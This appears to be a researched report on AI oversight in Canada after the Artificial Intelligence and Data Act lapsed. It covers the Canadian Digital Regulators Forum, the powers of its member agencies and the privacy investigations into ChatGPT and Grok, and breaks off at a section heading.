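# The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum and AI oversight in Canada after the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

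## What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have done, and what the forum is

Canada has no statute specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). The federal government proposed one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022, but Parliament never passed it, and the national AI strategy of June 2026 contains no plan to revive it. General laws on privacy, competition, broadcasting and copyright still apply when a business uses AI, and each has a regulator. Four of these regulators belong to the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum (the forum, or CDRF), a voluntary partnership in which they exchange information and study digital questions together. AIDA is a useful standard for assessing who oversees AI in Canada and what part the forum plays, because the bill was in effect the government's own list of the jobs an AI overseer should do.

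### The Act as the government tabled it

AIDA was one part of Bill C-27. The rest of the bill would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for businesses, and set up a tribunal to hear privacy appeals.

The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022) lists laws that already applied to many uses of AI: PIPEDA, the statutes on consumer products, food and drugs, motor vehicles and banking, human rights law and the Criminal Code. The government argued that a new statute was needed to fill the gaps these laws left. A person can complain to a human rights commission about discrimination, but may never find out that a biased AI system has discriminated against them. Many sensitive uses of AI fall outside any sectoral regulator's jurisdiction. The government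 also saw a need for minimum standards across sectors, and for more coordination and expertise.

The bill covered only private-sector activity in international and interprovincial trade. It excluded federal institutions, as well as products and services under the control of the defence minister or the two main intelligence agencies. Most of its duties applied to "high-impact systems", a term to be defined in later regulations. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual. "Biased output" meant, roughly, unjustified adverse treatment of an individual on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits.

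Within those limits, the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* describes provisions that come down to five functions:

1. Risk management. Whoever designed, developed or offered an AI system would have had to determine whether it was high-impact. If it was, they would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether those measures worked, and keep records, including the reasons for the classification.
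2. Public description and notice of harm. Anyone who offered or ran a high-impact system would have had to publish a plain-language account of its use, the content it generated, the decisions, recommendations or predictions it made, and the mitigation measures in place. The person responsible for the system would also have had to notify the minister, as soon as feasible, if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm.
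3. Ministerial orders and audits. The minister would have held an order-making power, meaning the power to issue binding orders without first going to court. The minister could have demanded records, required an audit at the company's expense on reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules, imposed remedies after the audit, and halted the use of a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Once filed in the Federal Court, an order would have had the force of the court's own.
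4. An AI and Data Commissioner. The minister could have designated a senior official under this title and delegated to that official any power under the main part of the Act except the making of regulations. The government planned an office that would begin with education and assistance and take on enforcement later.
5. Penalties and offences. The federal cabinet could have created a scheme of administrative monetary penalties, which do not need a prosecution. Courts could have fined those who broke the duties above or who obstructed or misled the minister. The Act also contained general offences: possessing personal information for use in an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from a crime; making a system available, knowingly or recklessly, that was likely to cause serious harm and did; and making one available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic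 loss, where the loss followed.

The maximum punishments depended on the offence, the offender, and whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment (the procedure for serious charges) or summary conviction (a simpler procedure).

| Offender and procedure | Breach of duties, or obstruction | General offences |
|---|---|---|
| Company, on indictment | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue | The greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenue |
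| Company, on summary conviction | The greater of $5 million and 2% | The greater of $20 million and 4% |
| Individual, on indictment | A fine at the court's discretion | A fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
| Individual, on summary conviction | Up to $50,000 | Up to $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

A company accused of breaching its duties could have defended itself by showing due diligence.

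These are substantial powers, but much of the bill depended on regulations that had not been written. Those regulations would have determined which systems counted as high-impact, what "material harm" meant and how the monetary penalties worked. The government allowed at least two years after royal assent to develop them, so even if Parliament had passed the bill in the autumn of 2024, the Act would not have taken effect before the autumn of 2026. Its duties would have been very new by now, and nobody knows how strict the regulations would have made them.

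### The amendments of 2023 and the end of the bill

Businesses and parliamentarians complained about the vagueness. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) responded in a letter from its minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to the House of Commons industry committee, with the text of proposed amendments attached.

The main change concerned the definition of a high-impact system. In place of criteria to come, a schedule to the Act would have listed seven classes of use:

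- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, at what cost and with what priority
- the use of biometric information to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates
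- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the individuals before them
- assistance to police officers in their law enforcement work

Cabinet could have added, altered or removed classes, after weighing among other things whether another law already regulated the systems adequately.

A second group of amendments covered general-purpose systems, which developers design for use in many fields. Before first releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess the effects of its foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, make best efforts to let the public recognise its output as AI-generated, and have a third party assess compliance. Any AI system, general-purpose or not, that a person could reasonably mistake for a human would have had to promptly identify itself as AI, with an exception for some consumer products.

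The amendments also partly addressed critics' objection that one minister would both enforce the Act and promote the industry. The Commissioner would have gained the powers of investigation and audit, including the authority to enter premises, copy data and test systems, and would have published an annual report. But the Commissioner's office would have stayed inside the department, and the minister would have kept the power to order remedies. The department wanted the Commissioner to act as a "central hub on AI regulation", able to receive information from other regulators and make arrangements with them. Those regulators included the three that had founded the forum five months earlier: the Privacy Commissioner, the Commissioner of Competition and the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC).

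Champagne urged the committee to move quickly, writing that without the Act, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years". The annex to the same letter, however, acknowledges that other frameworks already covered the activities in the seven classes "to some degree". The annex describes the law more accurately, both then and now. The remaining dispute is over how much this partial coverage is worth without the five functions above.

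Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) records a first reading on 16 June 2022 and second reading on 24 April 2023, on votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. A House committee then held 34 meetings on the bill between September 2023 and September 2024 but did not send it back to the House. Bill C-27 had not reached third reading or the Senate when prorogation ended the session on 6 January 2025. Prorogation closes a session without dissolving Parliament, and government bills that have not become law by then lapse unless the House agrees to bring them back in a later session.

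### Where federal policy stands

The government released its current policy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) sets out its commitments on law and safety under the first of six pillars. The government promises a modernised consumer privacy law with a "fundamental right to privacy", and online safety laws covering deepfakes and chatbots, among other things. It also promises to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation and to continue its review of the Privacy Act, which governs how it uses personal information.

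The measures for AI systems themselves are less binding. The government will spend $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. The government will also work on watermarking AI-generated content, renew funding for technical standards, and create a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" program to help buyers identify trustworthy products. None of these measures requires companies to assess or report the risks of their systems, and none lets an official order an audit. The list of key actions does not include a successor to AIDA.

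The law firm DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) finds no sign that the government intends to reintroduce standalone AI legislation. The firm expects safeguards to be added piecemeal across several statutes, with overlapping obligations for business. It notes that much of the technology sector had criticised AIDA as potentially stricter than the European Union's AI Act. Durell, Emery and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in their legal analysis *Canada's 'AI for All' strategy chooses flexibility over rules*, that no equivalent is coming in the near term.

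The first targeted bills, C-34 and C-36, would create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada (the proposed Commission). It would enforce both online safety and privacy rules, according to *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (Karadeglija, 2026). *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the November budget set aside that amount for it over five years. Until Parliament passes those bills, oversight remains with the existing regulators.

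### Where the forum came from

A Canadian forum had prominent advocates before AIDA existed. On 15 June 2022 the C.D. Howe Institute, a think tank in Toronto, published a memo to Canada's digital regulators by Konrad von Finckenstein, who had headed both the CRTC and the Competition Bureau, and Elizabeth Denham, who had been the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner. In *Canada Needs Coherent Digital Regulation (I)*, von Finckenstein and Denham (2022) argued that privacy, fair markets and content moderation now overlapped, while each agency still worked under its own statute and rarely collaborated with the others. They advised regulators to start cooperating within their existing mandates without waiting for Parliament, and said that success would show policy makers the need for legislation to support a joint approach.

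The second memo, *Canada Needs Coherent Digital Regulation (II)* (von Finckenstein and Denham, 2022), came out the next day, the same day the government tabled Bill C-27. It held up the UK's forum of digital regulators, the DRCF, as the model. The DRCF also had no statutory basis, but the heads of its four member agencies met every quarter and agreed on a collective workplan, the agencies seconded staff to it, and it had hired its own chief executive. Von Finckenstein and Denham wanted a Canadian version to link the Privacy Commissioner, the CRTC, the Competition Bureau and the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, who supervises banks and insurers.

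Three of those four, all but the financial regulator, founded the forum on 8 June 2023. The Competition Bureau's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum established to better serve Canadians in the digital era* (2023) announced the partnership the next day and gave AI and data portability as examples of the members' common interests. The Copyright Board joined in August 2024, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Copyright Board of Canada joins Canadian Digital Regulators Forum* (2024) described it as a source of expertise on copyright and changing business models.

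The four members do quite different work, as the Competition Bureau sets out on its page about the forum:

- The Competition Bureau is a law enforcement agency that protects and promotes competition for the benefit of consumers and businesses.
- The CRTC is an independent tribunal that regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, holding public hearings and deciding on the public record.
- The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) oversees compliance with federal privacy law and promotes individuals' privacy rights.
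- The Copyright Board is a tribunal and economic regulator that sets tariffs for collectively managed copyrights, settles individual disputes over them, and licenses works whose owners nobody can locate.

In May 2026, the CRTC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum hosting interactive workshop* (2026) listed their heads as Jeanne Pratt (interim Commissioner of Competition), Vicky Eatrides (CRTC), Philippe Dufresne (OPC) and Drew Olsen (Copyright Board).

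The chair rotates among the heads each year. Matthew Boswell, then Commissioner of Competition, was the first chair and handed the post to Dufresne after the forum's first year, according to Lexpert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum reports successful first year*. Eatrides took over in spring 2025 and is the most recent chair named on the Bureau's page. Under the annual rotation, another handover was due in spring 2026, but no successor is named on the members' pages about the forum, so it is unclear whether Eatrides still holds the post.

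### What the members have agreed to

The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum's *Terms of Reference* describe it as "an informal means" of exchanging best practices, doing research and solving problems. Participation is voluntary. The forum is not a statutory or incorporated body, it gives the agencies no formal advice or direction, and its decisions are not intended to bind them. Each agency remains accountable for its own mandate. The forum has no legal power to regulate anyone, so a company that makes or faces a complaint about an AI system deals with one of the member agencies.

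The heads of the forum's member agencies meet once or twice per fiscal year to confirm priorities and workplans, and a working group of senior officials and staff aims to meet quarterly. The chair sets priorities in consultation with the other heads, and one employee of the chair's agency serves as the secretariat. The British model, which von Finckenstein and Denham admired, is considerably more extensive, with quarterly meetings of heads and its own chief executive. The Canadian forum has still produced joint papers, including one on principles for AI.

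Other federal agencies can join the forum, or attend particular meetings, if all existing members agree. Neither the financial regulator nor the Canadian Human Rights Commission has joined. The Commission deals with discrimination, which was central to AIDA's rules on biased output.

The members agree to share research, market analysis, non-confidential submissions and news of upcoming initiatives. They may also tell each other about enforcement work, but only "within their existing authorities", so membership does not allow a regulator to give another agency a file that it could not otherwise lawfully disclose. A separate memorandum of understanding continues to apply to the anti-spam law, which the three founders enforce jointly.

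Nobody designed these arrangements to replace AIDA. The three founders set up the forum about six weeks after Bill C-27 passed second reading, when the government still expected the bill to become law. The members' current terms include an agreement to work together, where appropriate, as digital economy legislation changes. Bill C-27 would have helped them work together. Besides AIDA, it contained clauses allowing the CRTC and the Commissioner of Competition to make research agreements with the Privacy Commissioner, and setting out how they could disclose information to that office. Those clauses lapsed with the rest of the bill in January 2025.

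## The case that existing regulators can oversee AI by working together

One argument is that Canada can manage without AIDA because its existing regulators can oversee AI if they work together. This argument rests on four claims: much of the harm AI can do is already illegal, regulators who know their fields can act on it now, AI problems often fall under several regulators' mandates, and coordination keeps regulators from contradicting each other or duplicating work. Different people have defended different parts of the argument, and some also want new legislation.

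### The argument and its supporters

Mark Schaan, a senior civil servant, made the first claim to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 5 February 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026). Schaan is an associate deputy minister in the Department of Industry and had earlier developed Canada's first regulatory approach to AI. A Conservative MP asked him how Canada could draw red lines against authoritarian uses of AI while rejecting European-style regulation. Schaan replied that whether good outcomes require general AI legislation was "an open debate", and that there was "extraordinary room" to deal with AI harms through existing sectoral regulation. He said, for example, that medical device examiners can learn to judge the safety of devices that use AI, and that privacy law can let people know which of their personal information an automated system used in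 a decision about them.

The medical example is sound because Health Canada already regulates those devices. The privacy example depends on a right that federal law does not yet clearly provide. Bill C-27 would have let people request an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affected them. In *Issue sheets on the Study of challenges posed by AI*, staff notes prepared for Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne, the OPC says this change would have brought federal law closer to the law in Quebec and the European Union.

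Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, testified at the same meeting as Schaan but made a different argument. Solomon said that Canada's privacy laws were "still functioning" and promised to update them. He also pointed to the Canadian AI Safety Institute and to Bill C-16, which would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. These plans for legislation and research do not amount to a case for relying on existing regulators. By September he had publicly committed to a single powerful regulator instead, as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*.

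The claim that regulators can act now has better support. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes federal regulators turning to privacy, competition, consumer protection and human rights law after AIDA lapsed. A new AI regulator would first need time to hire experts and write regulations. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*, Dufresne (2026) told MPs that his recent investigations showed that Canadian law could already deal with major privacy problems. He cited cases against Pornhub's owner over intimate images shared without consent, the genetic testing company 23andMe over a breach affecting 7 million customers, and TikTok over children's privacy. None of these cases was mainly about AI, but they show that the OPC can pursue cases against large technology companies.

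The OPC's capacity is a concern, however. Complaints under PIPEDA rose by 109% in 2025–26, to 3,044, according to MLT Aikins' *Canada's new AI strategy and OPC Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's summary. The OPC attributes the rise partly to AI-enhanced search engines making people more aware of their right to complain. Regulators also can't oversee a system unless they know it exists. When OPC staff reviewed the federal government's new register of 402 AI systems in December 2025, they found at least 10 to 15 that the office had not known about and that probably involved personal information.

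The forum's members argue that AI problems cross their mandates. Matthew Boswell, then Commissioner of Competition, said at a 2024 conference that many concerns about AI "cut across our mandates", as Canada Regulatory Review reported. The Wire Report's *Coordinated effort is 'essential' in tackling AI policy issues* (2024) covers the same discussion among the heads of the four member agencies. Jasper Hau, an OPC investigator, told IAPP (2024), the association of privacy professionals, that no single member has exclusive jurisdiction over issues in the digital economy, and that the agencies often look at the same issues from different angles.

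It would follow that existing regulators should coordinate. In their second memo of 2022, von Finckenstein and Denham wrote that cooperation in the British forum helped regulators avoid working at cross-purposes and made outcomes more consistent and predictable for businesses and consumers. The British government has built its AI policy around existing regulators, giving them five principles to interpret within their own remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. Several witnesses recommended the British approach to the Canadian committee as an alternative to the EU's.

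This last claim is the least tested in Canada. Announcements from the forum's first two years list talks, papers and events, but no case in which members avoided a conflict or divided work they would otherwise have duplicated.

### Dufresne's more qualified position

Dufresne calls cooperation between regulators essential, but he does not treat it as a substitute for legislation. He told the committee on 2 February 2026 that privacy legislation should be central to AI regulation because personal information is central to AI.

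According to the speaking points in his issue sheets, privacy law should remain central whether Parliament chooses a standalone AI law or a sectoral approach. A standalone law should "fill gaps and not be a replacement for existing regimes", and it should make clear which activities it covers and which fall under privacy law. Any AI regulator must be able to collaborate with the OPC. The speaking points also recommend basing the rules on risk, so that low-risk uses do not face heavy regulation.

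The same notes explain why both the design and the use of AI need rules. Developers have to build some protections into the system, as the spread of sexual deepfakes has shown. Some harms are impossible for developers to foresee, so the law also has to govern how people use the system. Dufresne wants privacy law to include a duty to design products with privacy in mind and to assess the privacy effects of high-risk activities in advance. His office considers the government's voluntary code for generative AI, which has more than 40 signatories, a useful stopgap but not enough on its own.

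The OPC has an interest in keeping its own statute central, but Dufresne accepts that there could be gaps for a new law to fill, and he wants stronger powers for his office in any case. His position is compatible with a modest version of AIDA, so it only partly supports the case for relying on coordination.

### What the forum has published on AI

In its first year, the forum ran an eight-part series of talks by academics and industry experts for employees of its three founding agencies, according to the OPC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum marks successful first year* (2024). Grace Angkasa, a CRTC analyst, told the IAPP's 2024 conference that the members had set out to agree on a definition of AI, raise awareness of how it could complicate their work, and collect ideas for principles on regulating it. David Stenton of the OPC said the priority for the second year was to choose one AI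 topic and issue a joint policy recommendation on it.

The second year ended with a paper on synthetic media, meaning artificially generated images, video, text or audio. The forum published "Synthetic media in the digital landscape" on 18 September 2025, and each member wrote from the standpoint of its own mandate. The OPC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum publishes paper on synthetic media* (2025) summarises their contributions:

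- The CRTC discussed how synthetic media gives Canadian creators new tools, with possible savings in cost and gains in accessibility. It called for transparency about their use, to protect the creative industries.
- The Competition Bureau explained that deceptive deepfakes may break the Competition Act's rules on misleading marketing, as well as the anti-spam law. It also set out three considerations for designing labels on synthetic content.
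- The Copyright Board covered authorship and fair pay for creators, and how governments in Canada and abroad are responding.
- The OPC examined when synthetic media contains personal information, and confirmed that PIPEDA applies to any personal information used to make it. It described using someone's personal information to generate nude or sexual images without their consent as a "no-go zone".

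The joint material defines deepfakes, reviews regulation around the world, and sets out considerations for individuals and organisations. The review covers the EU's AI Act, initiatives in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the legal uncertainties that remain in Canada and elsewhere, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy database entry *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum released paper on synthetic media in digital landscape* (2025).

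The paper placed no new obligations on companies. The duties it describes come from statutes already in force, and companies are free to ignore the Bureau's points on labels. The OPC's announcement does not mention the kind of joint recommendation Stenton had described. The paper is still useful to businesses that do not know which laws apply to them, and to parliamentarians. The OPC included it in Dufresne's briefing package for the February hearing (OPC, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, 2026).

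For its third year, the forum planned a workshop and a series of articles on digital markets. One article, "Digital Design to Support Informed Consumer Choices", appeared in 2026. The forum's members list it among their joint publications, but the presentation *Designing for Privacy* credits it to the OPC and the Competition Bureau, so it seems to be the work of only two of the four members.

On 20 May 2026 the forum published "Canadian Regulatory Perspectives on Principles Informing the Development and Use of AI", the latest title on its publication list in the OPC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*. Collecting ideas for such principles was one of the aims Angkasa described two years earlier. The principles create no legal duties, so a company that disregards them breaks the law only if it also breaches a statute such as PIPEDA or the Competition Act.

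A half-day online workshop followed on 21 May. The CRTC invited businesses and other stakeholders to discuss how AI was affecting their fields, what might change over the next five years, and where they could collaborate. The programme included a panel of the four agency heads and a contribution from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight centre. The CRTC promised to release videos and a report, but the forum's publication list does not include the report.

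### What the members did under their own powers

The strongest evidence that existing law applies to AI comes from investigations the OPC ran outside the forum. It opened an investigation into ChatGPT in April 2023 after receiving a complaint. The next month it replaced that with a broader joint investigation with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta.

The four regulators announced their findings on 6 May 2026. According to the OPC's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had initially trained the chatbot in ways that did not comply with the privacy laws the regulators enforce. It had collected too much personal information and not obtained valid consent. ChatGPT also produced false statements about people, who had difficulty accessing, correcting or deleting their information. OpenAI has since significantly limited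 the personal information it uses to train new models, and it has promised to explain more clearly the implications of using ChatGPT. Dufresne therefore found the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but its changes, once complete, would settle the matter.

This is a success for existing law, though a slow one. The findings came three years after the complaint, and they concern how OpenAI initially trained and launched a product that has changed greatly since. The case also shows that separate regulators can investigate an AI company together when their statutes allow it. The regulators did not reach identical conclusions because their laws differ. Coordination can reduce inconsistency, but only a change in the law can remove differences of that kind.

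The OPC moved much faster against X Corp., which runs the social media platform X, and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. In late December 2025 xAI made it easier for X users to edit images with Grok, including other people's photographs, and users began producing large numbers of sexual deepfakes. One non-profit estimated that Grok generated about 3 million in 11 days, more than 23,000 of them showing children. The OPC took no position on the exact number. It opened its investigation on 15 January 2026 and reported on 11 June.

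The OPC's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) concludes that an AI-generated image of an identifiable person is personal information even if what it depicts never happened. Making a sexual deepfake therefore requires that person's express consent, which the companies had no process for obtaining. X and xAI argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible, but the OPC rejected this because the companies had built, hosted and commercially offered the tool. It also found the practice inappropriate in itself. This reasoning makes providers of AI tools answerable under a general privacy statute for what users do with them.

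The OPC cannot issue binding orders. It recommended that xAI suspend the image generator until it could show that its safeguards worked, but xAI refused, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The companies did add safeguards and agreed to submit quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is fully resolved, according to the OPC's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The OPC classed the complaint as well-founded but unresolved. A related investigation into X's use of Canadians' personal information to train Grok, which began in February 2025, was still open a year later.

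The OPC sometimes gets results without a formal investigation. After press reports that LinkedIn was training AI models on Canadian members' data without notifying them, the OPC raised the matter with the company, which paused the practice in November 2024. LinkedIn resumed it a year later, this time notifying members directly and letting them opt out.

The Competition Bureau's main AI project in this period was a consultation on algorithmic pricing, the use of automated tools to set prices, often in real time. It opened the consultation in the summer of 2025 and published a summary of the responses on 22 January 2026. Respondents worried about how pricing algorithms collect and use consumer data, whether companies pass that data to brokers, and how they obtain consent online. These are largely privacy questions, though the consultation was about competition, and the OPC's notes call algorithmic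 pricing a "cross-regulatory issue". The consultation was meant to inform the Bureau and imposed no requirements on companies.

The CRTC has also acted on AI by requiring human creative control over productions that seek certification as Canadian content, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC signals human first approach to AI in Canadian content certification*. The law firm questions how the CRTC will assess that control.

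The forum is hardly visible in this work. The OPC's announcement on OpenAI credits the provincial regulators but does not mention the forum, and the OPC's account of the pricing consultation refers only to the Bureau. The Grok report does use the forum's definition of deepfakes in discussing whether they contain personal information. This is a small contribution, but it shows how regulators can use a shared paper in enforcement.

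### How the four mandates would apply to one advertisement

A hypothetical case helps show what more the forum could add. Suppose a company promotes a face cream with a video in which AI has cloned a famous singer's face and voice. The singer never agreed to this. The company posts the video on social media, emails it to potential customers and runs it on television, with one of the singer's real recordings in the background.

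| Regulator | Law | Question for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Competition Bureau | Competition Act and anti-spam law | Does the false endorsement mislead consumers? |
| OPC | PIPEDA | Did the singer consent to this use of their face and voice, and is the purpose appropriate? |
| CRTC | Anti-spam law and broadcasting law | Do the emails and the television broadcast comply with the rules for each? |
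| Copyright Board | Copyright Act | Does a tariff cover the recording, and what payment is due? |

The Bureau and the OPC have the clearest grounds to act. A fake endorsement is the kind of deception the Bureau described in the synthetic media paper. For the OPC, the Grok findings suggest that the cloned face is the singer's personal information, and the same should apply to a recognisable voice. A face cream advertisement is much less harmful than a sexual deepfake, but the OPC's guidelines also generally call for express consent when a use falls outside what the person would reasonably expect. The CRTC's role depends on how the company distributes the video. The Copyright Board has the smallest role because its tariffs cover works and recordings, not a person's likeness. The singer would have to sue in court over any infringement.

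Coordination would be most valuable for the advice companies receive beforehand. An advertiser that read only the Bureau's material on labels might conclude that labelling the video "AI-generated" would make it lawful. A clear label might reduce the deception, but the advertiser would still need the singer's consent under PIPEDA. Joint guidance could explain both requirements in one place. The forum could also help its members send the singer's complaint to the right office and avoid giving the company conflicting instructions.

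The forum could do less once an investigation had begun. While AIDA was still before Parliament, Dufresne told MPs that the forum's members could not collaborate in investigations, although he could do so with the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The emails are a partial exception, because the three founders share enforcement of the anti-spam law. For the rest of the campaign, the Bureau and the OPC would each need to build its own case against the same company over the same video.

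## The case that coordination cannot do what the Act would have done

The cloned singer is a fairly easy case for the existing regulators because at least two of them enforce a law that clearly applies. Coordination is much less useful when no regulator has the power to act. The forum's members can combine the powers Parliament has given them, but they cannot create new ones, so they cannot supply any of AIDA's functions that are missing from Canadian law.

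### AIDA's functions today

The table compares AIDA's functions with the federal law now in force. It lists public description and notice of harm separately because different rules cover them today.

| AIDA function | Who performs it today | Under what power | What the forum adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making companies assess and reduce risks | Nobody across the whole economy; Health Canada for medical devices and Transport Canada for vehicles | Food and Drugs Act; Motor Vehicle Safety Act | Principles for AI, which companies may ignore |
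| Making companies describe their systems publicly | The OPC, but only for the handling of personal information | PIPEDA | Suggestions on transparency and labels |
| Receiving notice of harm | The OPC, but only for serious privacy breaches | PIPEDA | A place to discuss incidents, where members' own laws allow it |
| Ordering audits, remedies or a halt | The OPC can audit the handling of personal information but needs the Federal Court for an order; the Competition Bureau needs a court or the Competition Tribunal | PIPEDA; Competition Act | Nothing |
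| An AI and Data Commissioner | Nobody; the Canadian AI Safety Institute does research | None over companies | Shared research and staff learning |
| Penalties and offences | The courts and the Competition Tribunal; the CRTC for spam | Criminal Code; Competition Act; anti-spam law | Nothing |

The forum is most useful for sharing knowledge. It adds no power to issue orders or impose penalties, and more staff or more frequent meetings would not change that.

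The biggest gap is in the first row. The closest existing equivalent to AIDA's risk-management duty is a 2019 Treasury Board directive that applies to the federal government, which AIDA exempted. It requires departments to publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system. In its briefing notes of early 2026, the OPC counted 31 published assessments and described compliance as inconsistent. That fiscal year, it had made recommendations in seven instances about gaps such as missing assessments or a lack of bias testing. If departments comply inconsistently with a binding rule, companies are unlikely to manage AI risks better without one.

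For companies, the government has relied on a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which the industry department published in late 2023. Signatories commit to measures on accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and reliability. These resemble AIDA's duties, and the department described the code as "a bridge to regulations under AIDA", but those regulations will now never be made. A company can decline to sign, and the code itself carries no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments.

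The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, cannot replace a regulator either. It can inform standards and warn the government about a dangerous model, but it has no regulatory power to make a company withdraw one. The industry department leads the institute, which draws on the National Research Council and outside academics. At the start of 2026 its agenda focused on synthetic content, including ways to help people recognise it, such as watermarks and digital fingerprints. A Liberal MP on the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics asked Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, about the value of such institutes. He replied that measurement was important but that governments now needed to act on the results.

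### The power to give orders

The OPC's lack of power to make orders matters most when a company refuses to cooperate, as xAI did over its image generator. The OPC can then ask the Federal Court to order a change, but the harm may continue while the court decides. The CRTC can issue binding orders in its own fields, but it cannot lend that power to the OPC. Dufresne's briefing notes on deepfakes argue that criminal law is not enough and that his office needs "order-making powers to more effectively hold organizations to account". Parliament has since passed Bill C-16, the criminal law on sexual deepfakes, but has not given the OPC those powers.

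Workload makes this worse. Complaints to the OPC more than doubled in 2025–26, and Statistics Canada found that 19.2% of companies had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year to the second quarter of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier. The forum could help by sharing technical expertise, which is expensive and hard to recruit, but it has no power to investigate complaints.

This is a strong argument for changing privacy law, but a weaker one for AIDA. Parliament could give the OPC order-making powers without a standalone AI law, and Bill C-36 is one attempt to strengthen privacy enforcement. AIDA's orders would have covered different problems, including physical injury and discrimination, which may involve no breach of privacy.

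### A biased hiring system

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to rank job applicants, and the system consistently places women below equally qualified men. The amended AIDA would have put AI used in recruitment in its first class of high-impact systems. The developer and the bank would both have had to look for this bias and reduce it before anyone complained.

Today the main federal body responsible for this problem is the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which handles discrimination complaints against federally regulated employers such as banks. Neither the Commission nor the bank's supervisor belongs to the forum. The OPC could examine how the bank used applicants' personal information, and under its guidance, profiling that leads to unlawful discrimination is inappropriate. The forum's other three members have no obvious role unless the developer made false claims about the product.

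A rejected applicant would also have to suspect the system of bias before complaining. She sees only her own rejection, and the evidence of bias is in how the system ranked thousands of people. The government gave this problem as a reason for AIDA in 2022, and better cooperation between the agencies that receive complaints does not solve it.

If the employer were a shop in Toronto, provincial human rights law would apply instead. Ontario now requires provincially regulated employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring, so the applicant would know that AI was used, but not that it was biased. The forum has no provincial members. AIDA could have applied to the developer if the developer sold the system across provincial borders.

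According to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Senate committee studied AI and human rights between February and May 2026, and its concerns included algorithmic discrimination and the absence of "meaningful accountability mechanisms".

The forum could fix part of this by admitting more members, as its terms allow. The Human Rights Commission would be the obvious first choice, and regulators of health and product safety would bring experience of testing products before sale. But joining would not give the Commission new powers, and its existing ones do not let it require companies to check high-impact systems in advance, as AIDA would have done.

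### What the members can tell each other

Parliament can require regulators to work together by statute, as it did in the anti-spam law. Section 57 requires the CRTC, the Commissioner of Competition and the Privacy Commissioner to consult each other and coordinate their work. Section 58 lets them disclose information to each other where it relates to the recipient's duties, and section 59 limits the use of that information to purposes connected with the anti-spam law (Patterson, 2024, *Digital regulators forums*, a commentary for the law firm Dentons).

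No equivalent statute covers the forum's work on AI. Its members may share information about enforcement only "within their existing authorities", which in practice means the confidentiality rules in each member's own legislation:

- PIPEDA generally prohibits the Privacy Commissioner from disclosing what the office learns in its work. It makes exceptions for cooperation with provincial and foreign counterparts, which is why the OPC could investigate OpenAI with three provinces. It has no similar general exception for the Competition Bureau or the CRTC.
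- The Competition Act makes much of the information the Bureau gathers confidential. The Bureau may disclose it to enforce the Act itself, or to a Canadian law enforcement agency.

As a result, the Privacy Commissioner can work more closely on an AI case with a regulator in Washington than with the Competition Bureau, a fellow member of the forum. The members can still discuss public material, general trends and research, which is most of what the forum does.

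The privacy part of Bill C-27 would have narrowed this gap with its clauses on research agreements and on disclosure to the OPC. The 2023 amendments to AIDA would have gone further for AI by allowing the Act's Commissioner to receive information from other regulators. Both reforms needed Parliament to pass them. A new memorandum between the forum's members could set procedures for exchanging files but could not override the confidentiality rules.

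### The demand for binding AI rules

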